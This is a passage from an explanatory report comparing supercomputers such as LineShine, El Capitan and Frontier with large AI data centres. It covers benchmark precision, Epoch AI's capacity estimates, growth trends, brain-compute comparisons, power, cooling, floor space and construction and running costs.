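Lower precision raises speed in two ways. First, low-precision multipliers are smaller, so many more of them fit on a chip. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits and a 16-bit one has 11, which makes the 64-bit multiplier about 23 times as large. Second, memory can deliver four 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to deliver one 64-bit number.

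The HPL-MxP benchmark measures how much a machine gains from this. Like LINPACK, it solves a dense set of equations, but it first solves them in low precision, which gives an approximate answer quickly. The program then puts this answer into the original equations, calculates the remaining error in higher precision and solves for a correction. After a few rounds, the answer is as accurate as if the machine had used 64-bit numbers throughout. Almost all the operations are in the first step, so the corrections take little extra time.

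El Capitan leads this ranking with 16.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about nine times its LINPACK speed, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Aurora reaches 11.6 × 10^18 and Frontier 11.4 × 10^18. LineShine drops to fourth with 7.92 × 10^18, only 3.6 times its LINPACK speed. TOP500 attributes the small gain to LineShine's having only general-purpose processors and no dedicated low-precision accelerators.

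CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's B200 AI chips, gains the most, running 24.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on LINPACK. It has about a sixteenth of LineShine's LINPACK speed but more than 40 percent of its HPL-MxP speed. Which computer is fastest therefore depends on the precision of the calculations. For the same reason, LineShine's first place is weak evidence about AI capability. Experts told The Express Tribune (2026) that it might reflect China's wish to show self-sufficiency in computing more than the country's position in the AI race.

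### The machines that are not on the list

Most of the largest AI machines never appear in the TOP500. Participation is voluntary, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) explains why companies rarely take part. Running LINPACK takes machine time and engineers' time that a company could use to train or sell AI, and submitting the result shows competitors how much computing power the company has. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid American scrutiny and sanctions, so LineShine's appearance in 2026 is unusual.

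Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system with H100 chips, is an exception, and it shows how poorly LINPACK measures AI capacity. Eagle ranks seventh on that test with 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1.3 times Fugaku's 4.4 × 10^17. At the 8-bit precision used in AI, Pilz and colleagues give Eagle a peak of 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second, nearly seven times Fugaku's 4.3 × 10^18.

AI companies also compete with supercomputer centres for equipment. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the shortage of new machines on the November list to demand for new hardware from AI data centres.

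Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, measures these sites in H100-equivalents. It adds up the peak 8-bit speeds of all the AI chips at a site and divides the total by the peak speed of one H100, 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia advertises twice that speed, but Epoch halves the advertised figure because it applies only when the chip can skip zeros that occur in a fixed pattern. A site with a million H100-equivalents therefore has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second. It may contain fewer than a million chips, because a newer chip can count as several H100s.

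Meta's Prometheus is the largest operating site in Epoch's records, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026, or 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second. Epoch projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. It expected Prometheus to reach about a million in October, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in November. If those schedules held, all three sites now have about a million H100-equivalents or more.

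These numbers are less certain than LINPACK results, because nobody has timed a program on the whole site. Epoch usually estimates a site's power capacity from satellite images, building permits and company statements, and multiplies it by the efficiency of the chips the owner probably uses. It expects 80 percent of its estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value. For Prometheus, that range is about 580,000 to 990,000 H100-equivalents.

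The difference in precision makes it hard to compare such a site with the TOP500. On LINPACK, a million H100s might reach 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s if the network were fast enough. That would be 18 times LineShine's speed and about twice the speed of the whole TOP500 list. A site with newer AI chips would probably do worse on LINPACK, because manufacturers have been giving up 64-bit speed to make room for low-precision circuits. Dividing the site's 8-bit peak by LineShine's LINPACK speed gives a ratio of 900, but most of that comes from the difference in precision.

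### How fast the largest sites are growing

Since August 2024, the capacity of the largest AI site has doubled about every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only about ten record-holding sites, so it also tested the effect of data errors by randomly altering the sites' capacities and opening dates in 1,000 simulations. Most of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

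Growth will probably not be this steady. Epoch expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projects that two sites will each reach more than three million H100-equivalents around the end of that year. That would bring growth back to the trend, but construction delays are more likely than early completion.

Epoch's earlier study, by Pilz and colleagues, covers a longer period. They define an AI supercomputer as a set of AI chips on one campus that, when it opened, had at least 1 percent of the speed of the leading system. They searched the web for terms such as "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025 and found more than 20,000 pages. An AI model extracted the names and chip counts of possible machines from these pages, and people checked the results by hand. The researchers also used TOP500 entries, company announcements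 and searches by two Chinese-language analysts.

The researchers found 501 systems from 2019 to 2025. To estimate the growth trend, they used the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. They calculated each machine's speed by multiplying its number of chips by the chips' advertised peak speed. They used 16-bit speeds because 8-bit training was not yet common early in the period, so 8-bit figures would have overstated how useful the older machines were.

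On this measure, speed grew 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. The whole increase came from the number of chips and the speed of each chip, which both grew about 1.6 times a year. Summit, the leader in 2019, had 27,648 chips. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had 200,000 and was more than 50 times as fast. The speed of the fastest machine on the TOP500 list grew only about 1.45 times a year from 1994 to 2023.

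The study covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. It includes about 43 percent of Meta's capacity, but less than 4 percent of Google's own AI chips and none of Apple's machines. Governments are more open about their computers, so the sample probably overstates their share. These gaps affect the growth rate less because it depends only on the largest machines, though missing a few of those would still change it. Part of the difference between nine months and seven may also come from the method, since the newer estimate follows only the single largest site, at 8 bits, over a much shorter period.

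### How much of the peak a training run uses

Pilz and colleagues assume 40 percent utilisation for large training runs. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1, which it trained in 2024 on up to 16,000 H100s. Few companies have published such figures for their newest models.

Meta's percentages are shares of the 16-bit peak, which is half the 8-bit peak. At 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a fifth of the 8-bit peak that Epoch counts as one H100-equivalent. At 40 percent utilisation, a site with a million H100-equivalents would perform about 8 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits, but only about 4 × 10^20 if it trained at 16 bits.

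Much of the lost time comes from chips waiting for each other. In a large training run, each chip holds part of the model or processes part of the data, and the chips must exchange results at every step before they can continue. A slow chip or a congested connection delays the others, and if either breaks, the run can stop. A poor network lowers utilisation, but Pilz and colleagues estimate that replacing it costs only 10 to 20 percent of the whole machine's price.

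Usable speed also depends on software. AMD's MI300X has a higher peak speed than the H100, but the research firm SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training because its software was less mature. Machines with Chinese AI chips may lose speed for the same reason.

Utilisation can be much lower when a finished model answers requests. To produce the next piece of text for a single user, a chip must read the model's stored numbers from memory, and uses each one for only about one multiplication and one addition. An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second. At one byte per number, the chip performs about 6.7 × 10^12 operations per second, or 0.3 percent of its peak, which is no better than Aurora's share on HPCG. Companies avoid much of this waste by serving many users at once, so the chip can use each number for all of them before reading the next.

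Memory speed can therefore matter more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing power, but its memory is fast, and it performs about as well as the H100 on some of this work. Pilz and colleagues recommend comparing chips by memory speed for inference and by FLOP/s for training.

Pilz and colleagues calculated that, from 2019 to 2025, the largest company machines were about ten times as fast as the largest known final training runs required. They divided the operations in each run by its length and allowed for 40 percent utilisation. The comparison leaves out the experiments that come before a final run, which also take a great deal of computing.

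### Dividing by the brain

The table shows some of these speeds divided by three estimates for the brain: Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, Kurzweil's 10^16, and Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons.

| Speed | FLOP/s | Divided by 10^15 | Divided by 10^16 | Divided by 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 chip, 8-bit peak | 2 × 10^15 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| LineShine, 64-bit, sustained on HPCG | 2.2 × 10^16 | 22 | 2.2 | 0.022 |
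| LineShine, 64-bit, sustained on LINPACK | 2.2 × 10^18 | 2,200 | 220 | 2.2 |
| LineShine, 64-bit peak | 2.7 × 10^18 | 2,700 | 270 | 2.7 |
| El Capitan, mixed precision, sustained on HPL-MxP | 1.67 × 10^19 | 17,000 | 1,700 | 17 |
| Site of a million H100-equivalents, at 40% of its 8-bit peak | 8 × 10^20 | 800,000 | 80,000 | 800 |
| The same site, 8-bit peak | 2 × 10^21 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 |

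A single H100 exceeds Carlsmith's estimate at its 8-bit peak speed, but would fall slightly short at 40 percent utilisation. On LINPACK, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, it reaches only a twenty-fifth of the estimate. The 8-bit comparison seems fairer, since Carlsmith thinks 8-bit precision would probably be enough.

Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, which may not exist however fast a site is, so the last row does not show that two million minds could run there. LineShine also might not be able to run one brain at 2,200 times its natural speed. At that speed, a simulation that updates every millisecond of brain time would have less than half a microsecond for each step, and a message can take longer than that to cross a supercomputer.

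Memory allows fewer brains than computing speed does. If storing one brain's synapses takes 1,250 to 12,500 H100s, a million H100s can store the synapses of only 80 to 800 brains.

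## How much power and space do they need?

The five fastest supercomputers each draw between 16 and 42 megawatts while running LINPACK. The table shows the IT power that TOP500 lists for each machine and its power use per exaflop/s of sustained 64-bit speed.

| Machine | IT power (megawatts) | Sustained speed (exaflop/s) | Megawatts per exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 42.2 | 2.198 | 19.2 |
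| El Capitan | 29.7 | 1.809 | 16.4 |
| Frontier | 24.6 | 1.353 | 18.2 |
| Aurora | 38.7 | 1.012 | 38.2 |
| JUPITER Booster | 15.8 | 1.000 | 15.8 |

LineShine uses as much power as about 2.1 million brains at 20 watts each. A supercomputer's power use isn't always proportional to its speed. Aurora uses more than twice as much power as JUPITER to run at almost the same speed, and Fugaku uses about as much as El Capitan but runs at a quarter of El Capitan's speed.

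A supercomputer's power use also changes from minute to minute. Jim Rogers manages computing and facilities at the centre that runs Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. His *So… You want to install an exscale supercomputer?* shows the power Frontier drew during the LINPACK run for its 2022 debut. Over almost two and a half hours, the machine averaged 20.6 megawatts and peaked at 24.1. When idle, it still drew 6.9 megawatts. Rogers puts its average over a year at 18 megawatts, which adds up to 158 million kilowatt-hours, as much as 12,900 households use.

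### The 20-megawatt target

In 2007 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, asked the computer scientist Peter Kogge whether engineers could build an exaflop/s machine by 2015. Describing his study group's findings in *The Tops in Flops*, Kogge (2011) called power the biggest obstacle by far. Blue Waters, a supercomputer then under construction in Illinois, was expected to use 15 megawatts to run at 10 petaflop/s. Scaled up a hundredfold to one exaflop/s, it would need 1.5 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear power plant. DARPA wanted the exaflop/s machine to use no more than 20 megawatts and fit in 500 racks, the tall cabinets that hold a computer's parts.

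*Frontier* (2023), a paper on the Frontier supercomputer's design, explains that the 20-megawatt limit came partly from a budget calculation. A supercomputer cost about $100 million at the time and lasted about five years, which works out to $20 million a year. A megawatt of electricity cost about $1 million a year, so above 20 megawatts the owner would pay more for electricity than for the computer.

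A machine that performs 10^18 operations per second on 20 megawatts can use 20 picojoules (20 × 10^-12 joules) per operation. Arithmetic circuits used about 70 picojoules per operation in 2007, and Kogge expected engineers to bring that down to between 5 and 10. But an operation on 64-bit numbers also requires moving almost 200 bits, for two inputs and a result, often several times between chips, boards and racks. Kogge expected a conventional design to use 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation when this movement is included. At that rate, an exaflop/s machine would draw between 1 and 10 gigawatts.

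The group therefore started a new design, and Bill Dally, then at Stanford University, did most of the work. It ran the chips at 0.5 volts, about half the usual voltage. This cuts power by about three quarters, because power rises with the square of the voltage, but it also makes the chips slower and more prone to errors. The design still needed 67 megawatts and 583 racks. That estimate was optimistic because it assumed that programs would seldom fetch data from distant memory. A later study put the power at about 500 megawatts. Kogge concluded that an exaflop/s machine might not be possible in the foreseeable future.

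The US Department of Energy adopted the same limit. In *Top Ten Exascale Research Challenges*, Lucas, Ang and colleagues (2014) told the department that the goal was an exascale machine using 20 megawatts and that existing circuits used about ten times too much power. They did not expect gradual improvement to be enough. The department spent more than $300 million over eight years on research at six companies, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021).

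Frontier reached 1.1 exaflop/s in 2022 using 21.1 megawatts, or about 19 megawatts per exaflop/s. It therefore met the target of 20 megawatts per exaflop/s, seven years after DARPA's date, although its total power was above 20 megawatts. JUPITER has since reached a full exaflop/s on a total of less than 20 megawatts. Of the five machines in the table, only Aurora uses more than 20 megawatts per exaflop/s. Frontier gets most of its speed from GPUs, chips originally designed for graphics that perform many operations in parallel. Its makers also put stacks of fast memory beside the processors, which shortened the distances data had to travel, a concern of Kogge's.

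However, besides arithmetic speed, Kogge's group wanted about a thousand times the memory and storage of 2008 machines, which the Department of Energy could not afford. The department aimed instead to run real scientific programs 50 times as fast as its existing machines did. When Kogge and Dally returned to the question in 2022, they preferred HPCG to LINPACK as a test. LineShine reaches only 0.022 exaflop/s on HPCG. If it draws 42 megawatts on that test too, it uses about 1,900 megawatts per exaflop/s, almost a hundred times the target.

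### From the substation to the chip

Electricity travels to a large computer at high voltage so that less of it is lost as heat in the wires. A higher voltage delivers the same power with a smaller current, and the heat loss grows with the square of the current. At Oak Ridge, lines at 13,800 volts run from a substation to the computer building, where transformers lower the voltage to 480. For the same power, the current at 480 volts is about 29 times as large, so the same wire would lose about 830 times as much energy. Engineers therefore keep the low-voltage wiring short. For Frontier, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility installed nine 4-megawatt transformers inside the building.

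Power supplies in the cabinets convert the alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside each chip lower the voltage again to about one volt. Each conversion loses some energy as heat. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so at about one volt its regulators have to deliver hundreds of amperes to a piece of silicon the size of a large postage stamp.

A supercomputer turns practically all the electricity it uses into heat. Its calculations move electric charge around the chips but don't store energy or lift anything, so a computer that draws 25 megawatts gives off about 25 megawatts of heat. A cooling system has to remove this heat as fast as the chips produce it, which takes more electricity for pumps, fans and sometimes refrigeration. At a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.4, cooling and electrical losses take 0.4 watts for every watt that reaches the computers.

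### Removing the heat

Rogers's figures for four successive Oak Ridge machines show how the cooling changed as the machines grew.

| Machine | Year | Peak speed (petaflop/s) | Power (megawatts) | Main cooling method | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | 2009 | 2.3 | 7 | Air | 1.4 |
| Titan | 2012 | 27 | 9 | Air and refrigerant | 1.29 |
| Summit | 2017 | 200 | 13 | Water and air | 1.03–1.1 |
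| Frontier | 2021 | 2,000 | 29 | Water | about 1.03 |

*Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale* (2024) attributes the change to liquid cooling in Summit and Frontier to the heat from their GPUs. During the 2022 run, Frontier's 74 cabinets drew about 285 kilowatts each. If the cooling air warmed by 15 degrees Celsius, each cabinet would need about 16 cubic metres of it every second, which would be a very strong wind in a space that size. Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so 4.5 litres a second would remove the same heat. The water flows through metal plates pressed against the chips. According to Exascale Computing Project's *Frontier*, the cabinets are quiet because they are closed boxes without fans.

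Water as warm as 32 degrees can cool Frontier's chips, which run much hotter. This saves a lot of electricity, because outdoor cooling towers can usually bring water down to that temperature without refrigeration. Up to 10,000 US gallons (about 38,000 litres) of water flow through the system each minute. At that rate, absorbing 29 megawatts of heat would warm the water by about 11 degrees.

The towers cool this water by evaporating other water, which operators must replace. Rogers says they replace 200,000 gallons (about 760,000 litres) a day. That is plausible, since evaporating a litre absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so removing 18 megawatts of heat would evaporate about 650,000 litres a day. Operators must also replace the water they regularly drain to stop minerals from building up.

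A site that removed 1,000 megawatts of heat in the same way would evaporate about 36 million litres of water a day. Many sites could avoid most of this by circulating water in a sealed loop and blowing outdoor air over it, as a car radiator does. In hot weather, though, they may need refrigeration to cool the water enough, which uses more electricity and raises the PUE.

A low PUE doesn't necessarily mean that a computer is efficient, because PUE doesn't depend on how much work the chips do with their power. It also counts the small fans inside servers as computing equipment. Replacing those fans with water cooling can cut a site's power use and still raise its PUE, because the IT power falls too. Frontier's PUE of 1.03 does show that even perfect cooling would reduce its total power use by only about 3 percent.

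### The AI sites

The largest AI sites use far more power than any machine on the TOP500 list. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists their IT power in November 2026. The largest, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts, almost 25 times LineShine's power. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and Stargate Abilene about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

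These figures are capacities, so the sites may draw less power, whereas the supercomputers' figures come from actual runs. The capacities are also estimates. When Epoch AI knows which chips a site has, it multiplies their number by the power that each chip's server draws. Otherwise, it infers the power from the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images. It warns that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half its estimate, depending on fan speed, although its estimates were almost exact for the two sites where it could check them.

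Epoch expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, and for Abilene about 590 to 1,150 megawatts. The ranges overlap so much that the ranking of the three sites by IT power is uncertain.

Cooling and electrical losses add to the power a data center needs. Where it has no better information, Epoch assumes that total power at peak is 1.2 times the power used by the computing equipment (a PUE of 1.2) for very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and 1.4 times for others. At these ratios, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 megawatts in total and Colossus 2 about 1,320, so Colossus 2 might draw more power despite having less computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) compares one gigawatt of total power to the use of around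 a million American homes.

Companies are already building larger sites. Epoch projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will have 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. New Carlisle would grow to 1,925 megawatts, and Stargate New Mexico, Meta's Hyperion and Colossus 2 would each have more than 1,500. Together, these five sites would have about 9,100 megawatts.

### What limits the electricity supply

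Even Frontier needed new power lines, because its building had 15 megawatts available and the laboratory was prepared to buy a machine that used as much as 40. The laboratory ran two 13,800-volt lines from the substation, partly on 2.2 miles of new poles. Part of the route went through a forest, and the builders had to schedule their work around the breeding season of a local bat species. They could begin in 2018, before anyone had chosen a computer, because the laboratory had fixed the power limit in its request for bids. The first parts of Frontier arrived in September 2021.

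A gigawatt site needs far more than a new line from an existing substation. The substation at Oak Ridge can handle at most 280 megawatts, so New Carlisle's estimated total would need more than four substations of that size. Before connecting such a site, a grid operator has to check that its power plants and lines can meet the added demand at peak times. The operator may need new high-voltage lines, which cross many people's land and require permits. Manufacturers make large transformers to order, so a shortage can delay a site even when its buildings and chips are ready.

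A company can avoid part of the wait by generating its own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis. But turbines need a gas supply and usually an air-quality permit, and buyers may also have to wait for delivery.

Despite these obstacles, companies have built some sites quickly. Among those that Epoch tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, partly based on projections. The one-year figure is xAI's own plan for Colossus 2. Projected completion dates can slip. In November 2025 Epoch expected Fairwater to be fully operational by September 2027. It now expects the Wisconsin site to be finished at least half a year later than that, though the plans may also have grown since then.

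The power supply also has to cope with sudden changes in demand. During Frontier's LINPACK run, power demand changed by more than 10 megawatts several times, each within about five seconds. This happens when thousands of chips start or stop calculating together. AI training has the same pattern because the chips pause to exchange results. If a gigawatt site varied by the same share of its peak, its demand could jump by 400 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power plant. Batteries on the site can smooth out such jumps.

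Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled about every year from 2019 to 2025. Summit, the largest power user among the leaders in 2019, needed 13 megawatts, and Colossus needed about 300 in March 2025, including cooling. The machines also became more efficient, with 16-bit speed per watt rising 34% a year, but their total speed grew much faster.

If power demand doubled every year from 300 megawatts, it would reach about 950 megawatts by November 2026. The largest sites probably exceed that already, by Epoch's estimates. The same trend gives about 2,850 megawatts for June 2028, close to the 2,700 or so that Fairwater would need in total at a PUE of 1.2. Current construction plans therefore roughly match the trend for another year and a half.

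Pilz and colleagues project that the leading machine would need 9 gigawatts by June 2030, equivalent to the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial facility uses. They consider electricity a more likely limit than chips or money. The machine would need a site more than three times as large as Fairwater, built within two years of Fairwater's completion. Companies might instead spread a training run over several sites, each with its own power supply. That would make communication harder, because a signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre.

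### Why the machines take up so much space

Frontier's cabinets cover more than 7,300 square feet, or about 680 square metres, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Super construction at super scale*. Rogers gives 4,000 square feet, perhaps leaving out some of the space around them. Even the larger figure is slightly less than Tianhe-2's 720 square metres, though Frontier is 40 times as fast on LINPACK. Frontier has only 74 cabinets, far fewer than DARPA's limit of 500 racks, but they are very large. Each weighs about 3.6 tonnes, so builders had to pour concrete foundations down to bedrock beneath an existing building.

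The space needed for a given computing speed has been shrinking for decades. Kogge compared ASCI Red, an American supercomputer from 1997, with the PlayStation 3, a games console from 2006. Both had a peak speed of 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, but ASCI Red took up 150 square metres and drew 800 kilowatts, while the console took up 0.08 square metres and drew less than 200 watts. The comparison favours the console because its graphics chip reached that speed with less precise numbers. Supercomputers have stayed large because their owners use each improvement to increase speed.

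Besides the cabinets themselves, Frontier needs more than 90 miles of cable to connect them and another 50 cabinets for file storage. The cooling plant required over a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) of pipes and equipment. During a pressure test, a joint in one of the large plastic pipes burst and flooded the roof, and repairs took three weeks.

Heat is one reason supercomputers are so large. If air could remove only 20 kilowatts of heat from each rack, a 21-megawatt machine would need more than 1,000 racks, with wide aisles for the air. Liquid cooling lets engineers fit the same equipment into far fewer racks.

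Distance slows a supercomputer down. A signal in a cable or optical fibre travels about 20 centimetres in a nanosecond. Frontier's main processors tick two billion times a second, so a signal covers about 10 centimetres per tick and takes about 300 ticks to cross a 30-metre room. Switches along the way add further delay. A processor that needs a number from the other side of the room may have to wait for its request to get there and for the number to come back. Lucas and colleagues warned that without a fast and efficient network, an exascale system would be more like millions of separate computers in a data centre.

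Long connections also cost more. At these speeds, copper cables work over only a few metres, so longer links need optical cables with electronics at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. Frontier's designers saved money and equipment on these longer links by dividing the computing hardware into 74 densely connected groups. The links from each group to the others can carry only 57 percent of the data that the group's processors can send into the network.

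An AI campus takes up much more land than its computers do. At Frontier's density of about 30 square metres per megawatt, New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts of equipment would fit on about 3 hectares, or 8 acres, but the campus covers about 1,200 acres. Even at its planned 1,925 megawatts, the campus will take up about 0.6 acres, or 2,500 square metres, per megawatt. The rest of the land holds cooling equipment, substations, roads and open ground.

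### Heat per litre

A human brain has a volume of about 1.3 litres, so at 20 watts it gives off about 15 watts per litre. It is also liquid-cooled, by about three quarters of a litre of blood each minute. Carrying away 20 watts would warm that blood by only about 0.4 degrees.

An Nvidia rack of the type introduced in 2024 holds 72 AI chips and draws about 120 kilowatts. If the rack is 0.6 metres wide, 1.1 metres deep and 2.2 metres tall, its volume is about 1,450 litres and it gives off about 83 watts of heat per litre, between five and six times as much as a brain. Frontier's whole computer room gives off less heat per litre than a brain. The room covers 680 square metres, so with a three-metre ceiling its volume is about two million litres, and Frontier's 21 megawatts come to about 10 watts per litre.

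Supercomputers are therefore large mainly because they use so much power, not because they give off less heat per litre than the brain. At the brain's 15 watts per litre, LineShine, which uses 42 megawatts, would still fill about 2,700 cubic metres, slightly more than an Olympic swimming pool.

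## What do they cost to build and run?

El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer, cost about $600 million. If it ran all year at the 29.7 megawatts it drew during its LINPACK run, its electricity would cost roughly $22 million a year at typical American industrial rates. At that rate, the electricity would take about 27 years to cost as much as the machine, far longer than a supercomputer stays useful. The AI sites cost tens of billions of dollars each, and their equipment also costs much more than their power.

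### The prices of public machines

Governments usually announce a single round figure, which rarely covers the computer alone. The US Department of Energy announced $600 million for El Capitan in *DOE's NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019). Cray, the manufacturer, valued the contract to build the machine at about $523 million in a filing to the US financial regulator, which GeekWire quotes. That amount included several smaller systems for earlier delivery, maintenance and the services of Cray's analysts. The other $77 million or so presumably paid for research and development.

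Even the $523 million was an estimate. Cray and the laboratory agreed to adjust the price, or the size of the machine, if the cost of memory and storage changed before delivery, and Cray warned that the adjustment could exceed $100 million. When the laboratory dedicated the machine, Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) still gave the price as $600 million, but that figure may only repeat the original announcement.

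Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Exascale system expected to be world's most powerful computer* (2019) puts the cost of Frontier and the development of its technology at more than $600 million. According to the television station WBIR, the contract also included several early systems, a centre of excellence and years of support.

JUPITER has two official prices. The European Union's procurement notice on TED, its tender site, gives €273 million before tax for buying, delivering, installing and maintaining the machine. EuroHPC JU (2023), the European body that owns JUPITER, gives the same sum. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Europe's Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks* gives €500 million for the system and an expected six years of operation. The difference is €227 million, or about €38 million a year. If all of that went on electricity, the price would be about 27 euro cents per kilowatt-hour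 even with JUPITER at full LINPACK power, so the money probably covers other things as well. A trade report quoted by Lockwood says the €500 million excludes some of the storage.

Fugaku's price includes years of design work. Japan's Cabinet Office lists a budget of ¥107.8 billion from 2014 to 2020, about $1 billion at 2020 exchange rates. Of that, 17 percent was budgeted for the first four years, long before the machine was complete. Fugaku's director estimated in RIKEN (2021) that buying an equivalent machine commercially would have cost about ¥300 billion.

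Running Fugaku costs another ¥15.8 billion a year, according to *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」及び革新的ハイパフォーマンス・コンピューティング・インフラ（HPCI）の運営* (2024), a document from Japan's science ministry (MEXT). Even at a constant 30 megawatts, the machine would use only 263 million kilowatt-hours a year. If the whole budget went to electricity, each kilowatt-hour would cost 60 yen, or about 40 US cents, much more than large users normally pay. Much of the budget must therefore go to other costs, such as maintenance and staff.

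| Machine | Price | What the price includes | Price per exaflop/s, 64-bit, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | $600 million | Computer, early systems, development, maintenance | $330 million |
| Frontier | over $600 million | Computer, early systems, development, support | over $440 million |
| JUPITER | €273 million (about $315 million) | Computer, installation, maintenance | $315 million |
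| Fugaku | ¥107.8 billion (about $1 billion) | Design and construction | $2.3 billion |
| LineShine | not public | – | unknown |

LineShine's price is not public. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes its processors, network, memory and power in detail but does not give its cost. In 2018, LineShine's centre in Shenzhen was planning an exascale machine for about 3 billion yuan, then $470.6 million, according to *Planned supercomputer would be 10 times faster than today's No 1* (Cheng, Lu and Zhang, 2018). But LineShine's designers only began work on its hardware in 2023, so that figure may have little to do with what it cost. Its electricity bill is easier to estimate. At the 42.2 megawatts that TOP500 lists, it would use about 370 million kilowatt-hours in a full year. At about one yuan per kilowatt-hour, the rate that seems to have applied to Tianhe-2, that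 would cost 370 million yuan, or roughly $50 million.

### The price of an AI site

Companies seldom publish what an AI site costs, so the best figures are estimates. Epoch AI puts a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing equipment accounts for $30 billion of this. The other $14 billion pays for cooling and electrical equipment, the building, construction workers and land. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, because cooling and other overheads use some of the electricity.

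At $44 million per megawatt, Colossus 2, with about 946 megawatts of IT power, would cost about $42 billion, or about 70 times as much as El Capitan. At the same rate, the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with a planned 2,263 megawatts, would cost about $100 billion, which matches Epoch's forecast for the site.

AI equipment is also expensive relative to the amount of power it uses. El Capitan's whole contract comes to about $20 million per megawatt, while the computing equipment alone at a typical AI site costs $30 million per megawatt. El Capitan's contract dates from 2019, before the rush to buy AI chips, which may explain part of the difference.

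### From a purchase price to a yearly cost

A purchase price alone doesn't show what computing costs, because chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings do. The buyer also has to tie up a lot of money. Lenders expect interest on it and shareholders expect a profit, and their average required return is called the cost of capital. A standard formula turns a purchase price into equal yearly payments that cover both the equipment and this return:

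yearly payment = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the cost of capital and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. The fraction that multiplies the price is the capital recovery factor. At an 8 percent cost of capital, for example, the factor is about 0.39 for equipment that lasts three years and 0.19 for equipment that lasts seven. A $100,000 server would have to earn about $39,000 a year if it lasted three years, or $19,000 a year if it lasted seven, before electricity costs.

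Epoch AI uses this method to model a one-gigawatt American site full of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, with factors of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for the building and its equipment. After adding electricity, maintenance, staff, land, taxes and water, it estimates a cost of about $8.5 million a year per megawatt of IT power, or $8.5 billion a year for the site.

This does not quite fit Epoch's estimate of the purchase price. Applying the same factors to $30 billion of computing equipment and $14 billion of other costs gives $7.2 billion and $1.8 billion a year, already $9 billion before electricity, so the model must be based on somewhat lower purchase prices. An earlier version, for a smaller site with H100 servers, came to $10.8 million per megawatt. The total is probably accurate to within a few tens of percent, though an individual site could differ more.

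The annual cost depends most on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch finds that the site would cost about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. At an 8 percent cost of capital, $30 billion of equipment costs $11.6 billion a year over three years and $5.8 billion over seven, a difference that explains almost all of the gap between Epoch's totals.

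It is hard to predict how long an AI chip will be useful, because a newer chip may do the same job for much less electricity while the old one still works perfectly. The old chip is worth running as long as customers will pay more than it costs to run. The H100 came out in 2022, and in mid-October 2026 it still rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, three years looks too short an estimate of its useful life. But chips were scarce in 2026, and old ones could lose their value quickly if supply caught up.

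### How little of the cost is electricity

The electricity bill follows from Epoch's inputs. The site has a gigawatt of computing equipment, which on average draws 71 percent of its capacity. Cooling and electrical losses add 14 percent, a PUE of 1.14, and a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents:

1,000,000 kilowatts × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = about $590 million a year

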